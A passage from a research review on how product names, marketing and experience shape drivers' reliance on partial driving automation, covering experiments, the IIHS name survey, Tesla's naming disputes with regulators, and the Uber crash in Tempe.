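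Participants then drove about 31 miles on a Maryland freeway with a researcher beside them. About halfway through, the system stopped steering without advance notice, flashed a red light on the wheel and beeped. The figures for hands and feet come from video of four two-minute stretches of the drive.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew, after the drive, that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% | significant |
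| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% | significant |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% | .014 |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | .013 |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel | 6% | 23% | not significant (see below) |

The difference in hand position is roughly half a standard deviation, about as large as the effect of Iris on overall trust. Singer and Jenness analysed five driving behaviours, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below .01, which neither the hands nor the feet result meets. But they had predicted that the AutonoDrive group would keep their hands off the wheel for longer, so the hands result is unlikely to be a chance finding from running many tests.

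Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the hands result shows more reliance on the system but doesn't show that drivers watched the road less. None of the five behaviours concerned where drivers looked. The car's camera also warned anyone who looked away from the road for several seconds, which may have kept both groups watching.

### The handover

Response times to the handover are harder to interpret. The name and materials made no significant difference to whether drivers took the wheel within four seconds (p = .22). The researchers gave the percentages for five seconds but did not test them separately. With 76 drivers in the analysis, 23% and 6% are only about nine people and two people.

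The experiment may also have understated a real difference between the groups. The analysis left out drivers who already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began. They were the most ready to take over, and the DriveAssist group probably had more of them. Researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest takeover times. Some drivers may have waited because the expert beside them had not said anything.

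A driver who takes more than five seconds to respond to a beep and a flashing light is unlikely to have noticed an error that came with neither. A quick response is weaker evidence of whether the driver was checking the car's driving.

### Half an hour without a problem

Using the system did not correct people's false beliefs. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% did. The two groups' predictions about collisions differed significantly in all eight situations before the drive and in only three afterwards. But the DriveAssist group had become more confident, while the AutonoDrive group had not changed significantly.

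The road was quiet and the weather dry, so drivers rarely met anything that could have proved them wrong. They also found the system less frightening than they had expected. Singer and Jenness suggest that this good impression led drivers to think well of abilities the drive had not tested.

Drivers may respond differently once they see a system fall short of its description. Singer and Jenness summarise a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read an accurate, overstated or understated description of adaptive cruise control and then took three drives over six weeks. People who had read the overstated description trusted the system less after each drive and ended up trusting it least. An ambitious name might therefore reduce trust in a carmaker in the long run. But supervision matters most before a failure has corrected drivers' expectations, and on an easy road that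 could take months.

### The name and the sales pitch

Singer and Jenness changed the name, images, tone of voice and emphasis together, so they could not tell how much the name contributed. Waytz and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the name Iris either. A carmaker that renamed AutonoDrive but kept the image of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head might see little change.

After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. The group figures don't establish this, because the people who recognised the name as misleading may not have been the ones with false beliefs about the system.

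The form of training also mattered. People who had watched a researcher use the system on a real road kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the guide and 49% for those who saw the video. They were also the least likely to respond to the handover within four seconds (p = .043). Half of this group had seen the cautious DriveAssist demonstration, so watching the car drive itself may have persuaded people more than what the researcher said about it.

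Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, used much plainer materials in an experiment for the US Department of Transportation. Their 96 drivers watched a presentation about a modified Infiniti. One version said the car would help keep them in their lane but they would "likely need to intervene". The other said they might need to do so "in rare circumstances". The researchers also set the car to steer either well or badly, in which case it drifted from side to side and needed help with curves. A quarter of the drivers got each combination of description and steering, so the researchers could separate the effects of what drivers expected from the effects of what the car could do.

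On a 36-mile drive on public roads, people who had heard the more ambitious description were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, regardless of how well the car steered. This supports the hands result in the Cadillac. The system had no brand name like AutonoDrive, so a few sentences can change reliance without one. However, the two descriptions used different terms for the feature, "lane centering" and "lane keeping", so some of the effect could still come from wording that works like a name. Taking both hands off the wheel was also more worrying than in the Cadillac, because Russell and colleagues considered hands on the wheel necessary to supervise the car properly. The car did not warn drivers who let go.

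Researchers could directly compare the effects of a human-like name and a name that promises self-driving by giving all drivers the same car and instructions, but calling the system "Iris" for some, "AutonoDrive" for others and "DriveAssist" for the rest. None of the experiments described so far did this.

### An error with no warning

Russell and colleagues also staged an unannounced error, which the experiments with talking agents had not done. After the public-road drive, participants drove on a closed track at 40 mph. On some runs they answered text messages or watched a video, as they felt comfortable. On the seventh run, drivers faced one of two events without any alert. For some, a researcher in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to take the car over the right-hand lane marking. For the others, the car directly in front swerved away and revealed a vehicle braking from 40 to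 20 mph.

Drivers who had heard the ambitious description did not take significantly longer to deal with the event, although they were more likely to have had their hands off the wheel just before it. The published test statistic of 2.8 corresponds to a p-value of about .09, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect.

In 13 cases, drivers did nothing for six seconds and the experimenter intervened. Several drivers behind the slow vehicle left the braking to the adaptive cruise control. Nearly all of the people who failed to steer or brake straight away were paying attention, and some said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Judged by their glances at the road, these people would have counted as checking the car, yet they left the decision to it. They may have felt safer doing this on a test track with researchers on board than on a public road.

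After the event, drivers in every group were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but their stated trust did not change significantly. Similarly, in the experiment by Hock and colleagues, a voice delayed overtaking without raising trust.

In a 2018 simulator study that Singer and Jenness summarise, Körber and others gave people introductory information designed to either raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 car. People in the high-trust group looked away from the road more and were less likely to intervene when the car's driving was of doubtful safety. They also took over more slowly in an emergency and crashed more often. Some of this behaviour was legitimate, since a Level 3 driver may look away. But the lower rate of intervention is the clearest evidence here that what people read about a car can make them challenge it less, although the study tested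 a whole introduction rather than a name.

### What people infer from a name alone

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, conducted for IIHS to find out what the names of Level 2 systems suggest by themselves. Each driver answered questions about two systems chosen at random from five: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The interviewers gave only the systems' names, not the manufacturers.

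When asked about Autopilot, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. More people also thought it safe to look at scenery, read a book, text or talk on a phone with Autopilot, and IIHS reported that 6% thought it safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems. About 800 people answered questions about each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

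The name Autopilot suggests more ability than the other four. Singer and Jenness cite a 2018 survey by Nees in which consumers also associated Autopilot with a higher level of automation than other Level 2 names. But the IIHS results don't show that the name alone created the difference. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and their answers may reflect news stories and online videos as well as the name itself. Researchers would need to test invented names to separate the effect of a name from the effect of publicity.

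The answers also don't show what owners believe, because few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system available. Owners will have seen warnings on the screen and perhaps read the manual, and those whose cars require hands on the wheel soon learn this by driving. The Cadillac experiment suggests that such information can be effective, since almost everyone understood their role after training, even when the system was called AutonoDrive. It also suggests a limit, because the same training left many of them with false beliefs about what the car could detect.

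Finally, the survey measured beliefs about safety, not behaviour, and people's answers can also be too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not say that doing so was safe. A name that made drivers more confident about this would have made their beliefs more accurate.

### The California ruling

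Tesla has used "Autopilot" for its basic driver assistance and "Full Self-Driving" for more capable software. Drivers must supervise both. In 2017, Christopher Hart, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, warned that the name Autopilot might lead drivers to think they need not pay attention. He was commenting on a fatal crash in which the board had identified overreliance on the system as a factor.

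In December 2025, an administrative law judge in California found that Tesla's advertising had broken state law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had objected to the product names and the descriptions that accompanied them. In one description, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Tesla said the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that such messages led drivers to rely on the technology to a dangerous degree.

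The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company time to correct its marketing. The Los Angeles Times reported a deadline of 90 days, while Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Hits Back At California DMV For Forcing Rebrand*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, put it at 60. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences.

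Reports differ on where Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot". Asianet Newsable mentions only California. According to Liberal.gr's *«Μάχη» Tesla με Τμήμα Μηχανοκίνητων Οχημάτων της Καλιφόρνια για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση*, a Greek news report, Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot system in the United States and Canada in January. California is the only market where both reports support the name change. If the Greek report is right, Tesla changed the product as well as the name, so nobody could attribute a later change in North American drivers' behaviour to the name alone.

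Tesla complied but sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the ruling and regain the right to use both names. It argued in its court filing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It also argued that the DMV had never proved that California consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive without a human at the wheel.

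The research gives each side some support. Tesla can point out that 88 of 90 people in the Cadillac experiment understood their duty to pay attention, whatever the system's name. The IIHS survey cannot prove that Tesla's customers were confused, because most respondents were not Tesla customers and the interviewers gave them no warnings. But the Cadillac experiment also suggests that clear statements are not enough. The AutonoDrive group received accurate statements too, and more than half of its members still did not know after the drive that the system ignored vehicles at the sides, so someone can know that a car isn't autonomous and still expect it to avoid a lorry that is changing lanes.

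The DMV's claim about over-reliance goes beyond what these studies found. The studies show that ambitious descriptions lead drivers to take their hands off the wheel more, and the simulator study suggests that such descriptions can also make drivers intervene less. None tested the name "Full Self-Driving" or measured how closely Tesla drivers watch the road.

Buyers have had trouble pursuing similar complaints as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that, in a separate lawsuit, a federal appeals court ruled that buyers who say Tesla misled them could not sue as a class, because nothing proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers asked the full court to reconsider. The difficulty suggests one reason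 for regulators to concentrate on product names, since nearly all buyers see the name even if they see different web pages and videos.

### "Assisted Driving" in Europe

Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving software "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China, where new rules restrict how carmakers market automated driving, according to Automotive World's *Tesla drops the FSD brand in China*. In October 2026, it then changed the name in Europe from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving".

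Tesla changed the name in Europe while negotiating approval for the software across the European Union. The Dutch vehicle authority had been the first to approve it nationally, in April 2026. On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry said that the old name could mislead people because the driver must watch the road constantly and remains fully responsible. It also said that Tesla had proposed the new name in talks in September. UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections* describes the renaming as part of an agreement under which Germany would support EU approval. Germany also wanted the car to exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, while the version approved in the Netherlands could exceed it by up to 50%.

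Other governments had raised similar objections. Italian officials wrote that the name and Tesla's promotional material could make users think the car had unsupervised functions like those at Level 3, according to The Indian Express' *Tesla renames ‘Full Self-Driving’ to ‘Assisted Driving’ in Europe*. That mistake would be dangerous because the car needs constant supervision. Swedish consumer-protection authorities had asked the country's transport agency to assess whether the marketing misled buyers into thinking the car was fully autonomous.

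Tesla also adopted the new name on its British website. The United Kingdom plans to reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles that need no human monitoring. The law is expected to take effect on 7 January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*. In the United States, Tesla still called the software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in October 2026.

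The new name better describes a system that needs a supervisor, but it is less clear how much the rest of Tesla's message has changed. Tesla updated its online owner's manuals, according to Fakti.bg's *Tesla drops Full Self-Driving name in Europe*. But UA.News reports that the new German product page largely repeated the American one with the name replaced. The page still said that the car could take drivers "almost anywhere" under their supervision and with minimal intervention, and that the system was seven times safer than human drivers. If the emphasis and images accounted for most of the effect in the Cadillac experiment, a modest name may not do much to lower drivers' expectations while the page still makes such ambitious claims.

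The EU vote had not taken place by 2 December 2026. A committee of national experts met in June and October without voting, and the European Commission postponed a meeting planned for 1 December to 15 December (Grassi, *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*). The draft agenda for that meeting lists the request for examination "with possible vote", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, so the committee could put the decision off again. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

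The name is no longer the main obstacle to EU approval. France has raised concerns about speeding and driver attention, and has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. The Commission has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). If the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too.

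### Measuring the effect of a new name

None of the news reports on the European name change gives figures for how drivers behaved before and after it. The Dutch authorities said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered around 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, all under the old name. These figures don't show how often drivers looked away or corrected the car, so they are little evidence of whether drivers questioned its driving.

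Tesla probably has the data for a better study. In Europe, a cabin camera checks whether drivers are watching the road, and drivers receive a "strike" if they look away during a manoeuvre. Researchers could compare strikes per thousand kilometres in the Netherlands before and after the name change in October 2026, using the United States, where the name stayed the same, as a control. They could also count how often drivers braked or steered without a prompt.

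Even then, they would have to separate the effect of the name from the effects of everything else that changed. Dutch drivers had used the software for only about six months when Tesla renamed it, and many would have become more relaxed with experience under any name. A lower speed cap would give them less reason to brake. Software updates could change how often the car makes mistakes, and so how often a careful driver overrides it. Existing owners also know the system's old name, and a new label on a website may not change what they think of it.

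Any effect of the name should be easier to see in people who start using the software after the change, because they have little experience to outweigh it. Researchers could compare their first few hundred kilometres with those of earlier beginners in the same model. In a better test, researchers would give new users the same car and manual but randomly vary the name on the screen.

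## Automation complacency without human-like features

People can monitor automation much less closely even when it has no human-like features, and this drop is the baseline for judging any effect of adding them. Psychologists measured the drop in 1993 on a desktop computer, and crash investigators have since blamed it for deaths on the road. Most of this evidence is about whether people question the automation, measured by their glances, the failures they detect and their interventions. Two of the driving studies also measured trust.

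### Three tasks on a desktop computer

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants manually performed a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel, while an automated routine detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice them.

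For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine noticed roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the changeable routine noticed roughly four-fifths.

Suppose the routine fails 30 times. With constant reliability, about 20 of those failures go unnoticed. With variable reliability, about six do.

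The difference is big enough to cancel out the benefit of a better machine. Suppose 100 malfunctions occur:

| Routine | Missed by the routine | Missed by the person too |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12 or 13 | about 8 |
| Variable, 72% reliable on average | 28 | about 6 |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 44 | about 29 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded detection rates, assuming that people missed two-thirds of failures at both constant levels. On that assumption, a person working with the variable routine leaves slightly fewer malfunctions undetected than a person working with the best routine, even though the variable routine itself misses more than twice as many.

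The bottom row is the most surprising, because a routine that misses 44% of malfunctions plainly needs watching. Paying less attention makes sense only when the routine is nearly always right. People seem to have settled into a pattern of attention when the machine's behaviour stayed the same, whether or not it was good.

In a second experiment, the participants' only task was monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So steady reliability made people worse at detecting failures only when they had other work to do.

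This second result is less reassuring than it might seem. A Level 2 driver's only official task is to supervise the car, but drivers bring their own competing tasks, such as using a phone. Watching for hazards is also tiring when there is nothing else to do. People supervising a simulated Level 2 car get worse at spotting hazards over a drive of about 40 minutes, and they report high workload and stress.

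The simulation also differed from driving in that its automation failed every few minutes. A good Level 2 system may go for weeks without a serious error. People are generally worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so the experiment probably understates how many a driver would miss on an ordinary commute. But nobody could die in the simulation, so a driver has a much stronger reason to keep watching.

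### Experts, instructions and a defence of the inattentive

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that neither training, instructions nor working in a team prevents automation bias. These findings fit the experiment with Super Cruise, in which nearly everyone knew the driver's duties but some were still slow to take the wheel.

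But "complacency" is a loaded word for what may be a reasonable decision. Moray and Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). A person with three tasks cannot stare at one of them, so they have to take turns, and they should look at a dependable machine less often than at an undependable one. In rough terms, another look is worth taking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the look will catch a failure in time, L is the harm this would prevent, and c is what the person's other tasks lose in the meantime. As the machine improves, p falls, and the sensible gap between looks gets longer.

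Someone who checks a gauge as often as they should will still miss some faults. If they check every 20 seconds and each fault shows for only 10 seconds, they will catch half of them. A 50% detection rate therefore doesn't show that anyone was careless. To show that, a researcher would have to work out how often a well-organised person should look and then show that people looked less often.

In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, the people who scored as prone to complacency caught more failures than the others in one condition, even though the word "complacency" suggests a smug attitude.

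The objection is convincing for the 87.5% reliable routine, where participants had few failures to find and two other tasks to do. It is less convincing for the 56.25% reliable routine, because failures were frequent and participants had good reason to look for them. Still, we can't determine the ideal rate from this experiment alone.

In a car, L may be someone's life and c is often only a few dull minutes, so the rule favours looking almost all the time, even if p is tiny. Drivers who look away may be applying the right rule with a bad estimate of p. Someone who has seen no serious failure in a month may conclude that the car never has one, but a month is much too short to tell.

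### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensors, a camera facing the operator and records from a video-streaming service.

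The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. It drove itself around a fixed 11.2-mile loop while one employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her job was therefore close to that of a Level 2 driver, although Uber designed the system to drive the whole route without help. She interacted with the system through a tablet, two controls on the centre console and audible alerts. The investigators do not describe any name, character or conversation that might have made the car seem human.

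| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification changes between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
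| 1.5 s | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back its braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Travelling at 37 mph | Brakes |

The car had detected the woman early enough, but it could not predict her path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

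Uber had designed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently for false alarms. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, if the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

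This left the operator as the main safeguard. The street lights were adequate and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash, but the operator had about one second.

### What the operator had been doing

The operator's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly 11 of them (34%) looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds.

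She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had shown nothing that needed a response and recorded no touches at that point.

The share of the drive the operator spent looking down was about twelve times the share that participants in the 2014 experiment spent looking away in either automated car. Their drive lasted six minutes, whereas she had a phone and a long shift ahead, so the ratio is weak evidence about the cars. Her case does show how inattentive a person can be without any human-like cue.

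Earlier on the same trip, the system had sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. Her response time gave no cause for concern, but she later failed to notice a danger that the system had not announced. Most takeover experiments with talking agents do not test whether people who respond to alerts also notice unannounced dangers.

NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but there are some reasons for caution. The investigators themselves call the 26.5-second look deliberate, and her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road. She may have decided to watch the programme before she had seen how the car drove that evening. The investigators also had no comparable recording of her in an ordinary car, so they couldn't show that she used her phone less when she had to steer.

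But her confidence could have come from earlier shifts. She had completed the loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times altogether. A run of good trips is weaker evidence against rare failures than it seems. If an event has not happened in n independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% limit. So 73 loops without hitting anyone could not rule out a car that hits someone about once every 24 loops.

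### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber prohibited operators from using their phones while driving and could fire them for it. It also trained them for at least three weeks, including practice with motorised dummies that moved into the road like jaywalking pedestrians. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. If training and clear instructions were enough to prevent complacency, this programme should have nearly eliminated it.

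Uber did much less to check whether operators followed the rules. Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy through these reviews, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator in the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

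Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. This also removed a colleague who might have noticed the operator's inattention. Logging was simpler on the new tablet, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to do it. The job became more like the multi-task condition in the 1993 experiment, in which a second duty allowed complacency to develop.

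The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. These findings partly answer the complaint that the term "complacency" blames individuals. Attention predictably declines in such a job, so an employer that relies on it has to check that operators are still paying attention, but a private owner of a Level 2 car has no supervisor who could check.

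### Drivers who look and still crash

The operator in Tempe wasn't watching the road, but watching it doesn't guarantee that a driver will respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a car with very reliable automation on a test track. After half an hour, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not react.

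Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Some cars also issued reminders, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but didn't prevent these crashes.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. After the car had handled everything for thirty minutes, a driver could see the obstacle and assume the car would handle that too. As in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, the closed track may have made waiting feel safer.

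It's debatable whether to call this complacency, since complacency is usually defined as insufficient monitoring and these drivers were monitoring. But they did not question the car in the most important sense, which is deciding that it was wrong and braking. A human-like voice could strengthen the same expectation, because drivers would expect a car that seems to notice things to have noticed a stationary vehicle. Nobody has repeated the test with and without such a voice, but more than a quarter of drivers crashed without one.

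### A month with partial automation

Short experiments can't show how drivers change as a car becomes familiar. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to twenty volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them on everyday trips. Some had a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system controlled steering and speed, and others had a Range Rover that could control only speed.

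Drivers with Pilot Assist behaved much as usual at first. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also about twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove the car themselves.

The sample was small, and drivers chose when to switch the system on, probably on easy roads, where a glance at a phone is less dangerous. But the same people changed over the month in the same cars, which is hard to explain by the cars' personality. Their voices and names were no more human in the fourth week than in the first, but the drivers' experience of the cars had changed.

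Crash investigations are consistent with this but cannot measure the change. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

American courts and regulators were still dealing with similar crashes in 2025. In January, NHTSA stepped up its investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system after two night-time collisions with stationary vehicles killed three people in 2024. In August, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, so the case doesn't clearly show a driver waiting for the car to brake.

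Since 2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA. These reports are of limited use here because they don't include how many miles people drove with the systems on. A rise in crashes could mean drivers had become less attentive, or just that more of them owned such cars.

### Trust and a video on the steering wheel

The field trial recorded behaviour but can't show whether the drivers who trusted the car most were the ones who stopped watching. *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) examined this with 48 drivers in China, none of whom had used an automated car before. The researchers used a questionnaire about trust in automation to split the drivers into a high-trust and a low-trust half.

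Each driver then spent half an hour in a simulated automated car on a monotonous motorway. A tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played either a variety show or the news. Pictures of pedestrians appeared at the sides of the screen every 20 to 100 seconds, and drivers had to brake when they saw one. A response counted as correct if it came within 2.1 seconds.

The high-trust drivers spent more time looking at the video and reported a lower workload. They were also slower and less accurate at braking for the pedestrians, mainly at the start. In the first ten minutes, they were less accurate whichever video they watched. In the second ten minutes, the difference remained only among those watching the news, and by the last ten minutes it had disappeared.

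This is some of the most direct evidence that trust goes with less checking, and the car had no human-like features that could have produced the trust. But the researchers measured trust without trying to change it, so people who trust automation may differ in other ways, such as being more easily bored or less anxious behind the wheel. The simulated car also never made a mistake that drivers had to catch. Braking for pedestrians was a separate task, which shows whether drivers were looking but not whether they doubted the car.

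The results for how long people looked at the road are less clear than those for the video. In the first ten minutes, the high-trust group spent about 27% less time looking ahead. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value was .060, just above the usual threshold. The difference over the whole drive was not significant.

Drivers also spent more time on the variety show video than on the news video, and a panel of ten people had rated the variety show as more interesting. So what looks like trust in a car may depend partly on what else there is to watch.

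### Do trusting people react more slowly?

A person who generally trusts other people might treat an automated car as a teammate and leave the work to it. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) reports a result of this kind and calls it "social complacency". If the result holds up, it would connect complacency to the studies of human-like cars, because people would be bringing social habits even to a machine without a voice or a face.

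The participants were 30 male university students and other young men aged 18 to 26, all new to automated driving. They did 20 trials on a desktop simulator in each of three conditions, always in the same order: Level 4 automation, manual driving and Level 2 automation. In each automated condition, five of the 20 trials contained a real hazard that the automation failed to handle.

After an adjustment for practice, people took about 1.1 seconds longer to brake in both automated conditions than in manual driving. This difference overstates the effect of inattention, because in manual driving everyone braked on all 20 trials and could have a foot ready each time. With the automation on, they first had to decide whether to intervene, and at Level 2 they lost points for braking unnecessarily.

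People were also poor at telling real hazards from false alarms and normal operation. The researchers measured this with d′ (d-prime), which is zero if someone brakes equally often whether or not there is a hazard. It was 0.81 at Level 2 and 0.28 at Level 4. For someone with no bias towards braking or waiting, a d′ of 0.81 means braking for about 66% of hazards and in 34% of trials without one. At 0.28, the figures are about 56% and 44%, which is not much better than guessing. The Level 2 instructions told participants to monitor the system, which may explain why they did better there.

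The result about interpersonal trust came from an exploratory analysis. Men who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in other people slowed down more between manual driving and Level 2 (r = .39, p = .035). Because the sample was only 30 people, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about .03 to .66, so the true relationship could be strong or practically nothing. A study of this size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of .3, and it would take about 84 people to raise that to the usual 80%.

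The other figures give more reasons for doubt:

- The correlation based on ranks, which a few unusual people affect less, was .34 and not significant.
- Tang and colleagues compared six questionnaire scores with six measures of performance and attention, which makes 36 correlations. About two of those would reach significance by chance if none of the relationships were real.
- A personality score called psychoticism, which covers traits such as coldness and hostility, predicted the same slowdown slightly better (.46). A finding that both trusting people and cold people slow down is difficult to explain as social loafing.
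- The published slope is 0.60 for each standard deviation of interpersonal trust. If that is in seconds, it is too big. The reaction times in the paper vary so little between people that a correlation of .39 allows a slope of at most about 0.36.

The men with more trust in other people also had less initial trust in automation. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a paradox, in which a driver says he is wary of the machine but still relies on it like a partner. However, they didn't ask whether anyone thought of the car as a partner. The slowdown could equally come from caution, fatigue at the end of a fixed sequence, or the tablet that displayed the Level 2 system's information.

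Even if a larger study confirmed the correlation, it would concern differences between people rather than between cars, and carmakers cannot control how much their customers trust their neighbours. The result would matter for design only if a name or voice slowed trusting people further. Testing that would require an experiment comparing a human-like car with a plain one.

### Experience compared with an impression of a mind

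In all these cases, people had ordinary reasons to stop checking. The machine had worked so far, something else needed their attention or seemed more interesting, and watching a car drive itself is boring. A driver who thinks of the car as just a good appliance can stop checking for any of these reasons.

Complacency from experience grows over hours or weeks, whereas a talking car can give an impression of a mind from its first greeting. If that impression also makes people check the driving less, the lapse should happen earlier, though it could look identical on camera.

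In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trust that people brought with them made the most difference in the first ten minutes, and that difference faded as everyone spent longer in the car. If a personal name works the same way, its effect would be greatest in a new owner's first drives and hard to detect after a month. This is only a guess, since the difference may instead have faded because both groups grew tired. De Visser's work on trust resilience suggests that human-likeness might instead matter later, when a plain machine's errors would have made people watchful again.

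The measured effects of automation itself are larger than those of human-like cues. In the 2014 experiment, people looked away more once they no longer had to steer, and the name and voice had no detectable additional effect. Takeover times with the four talking agents at Virginia Tech differed by at most 0.06 seconds, whereas automation added about a second in the 2026 study. These tasks were too different for an exact comparison, and most of the experiments with human-like cars were too short for complacency to develop. Still, before attributing a driver's inattention to a voice, a researcher has to subtract the inattention that would have occurred without it.

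A voice also helps with some of these causes more than others. An agent can help when the problem is boredom, as the assistant in Nottingham did when it kept drowsy drivers alert. It would have been less likely to help in Tempe, where the NTSB ruled out fatigue and the operator already had something to entertain her.

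## Assistants that speak for a car they do not drive

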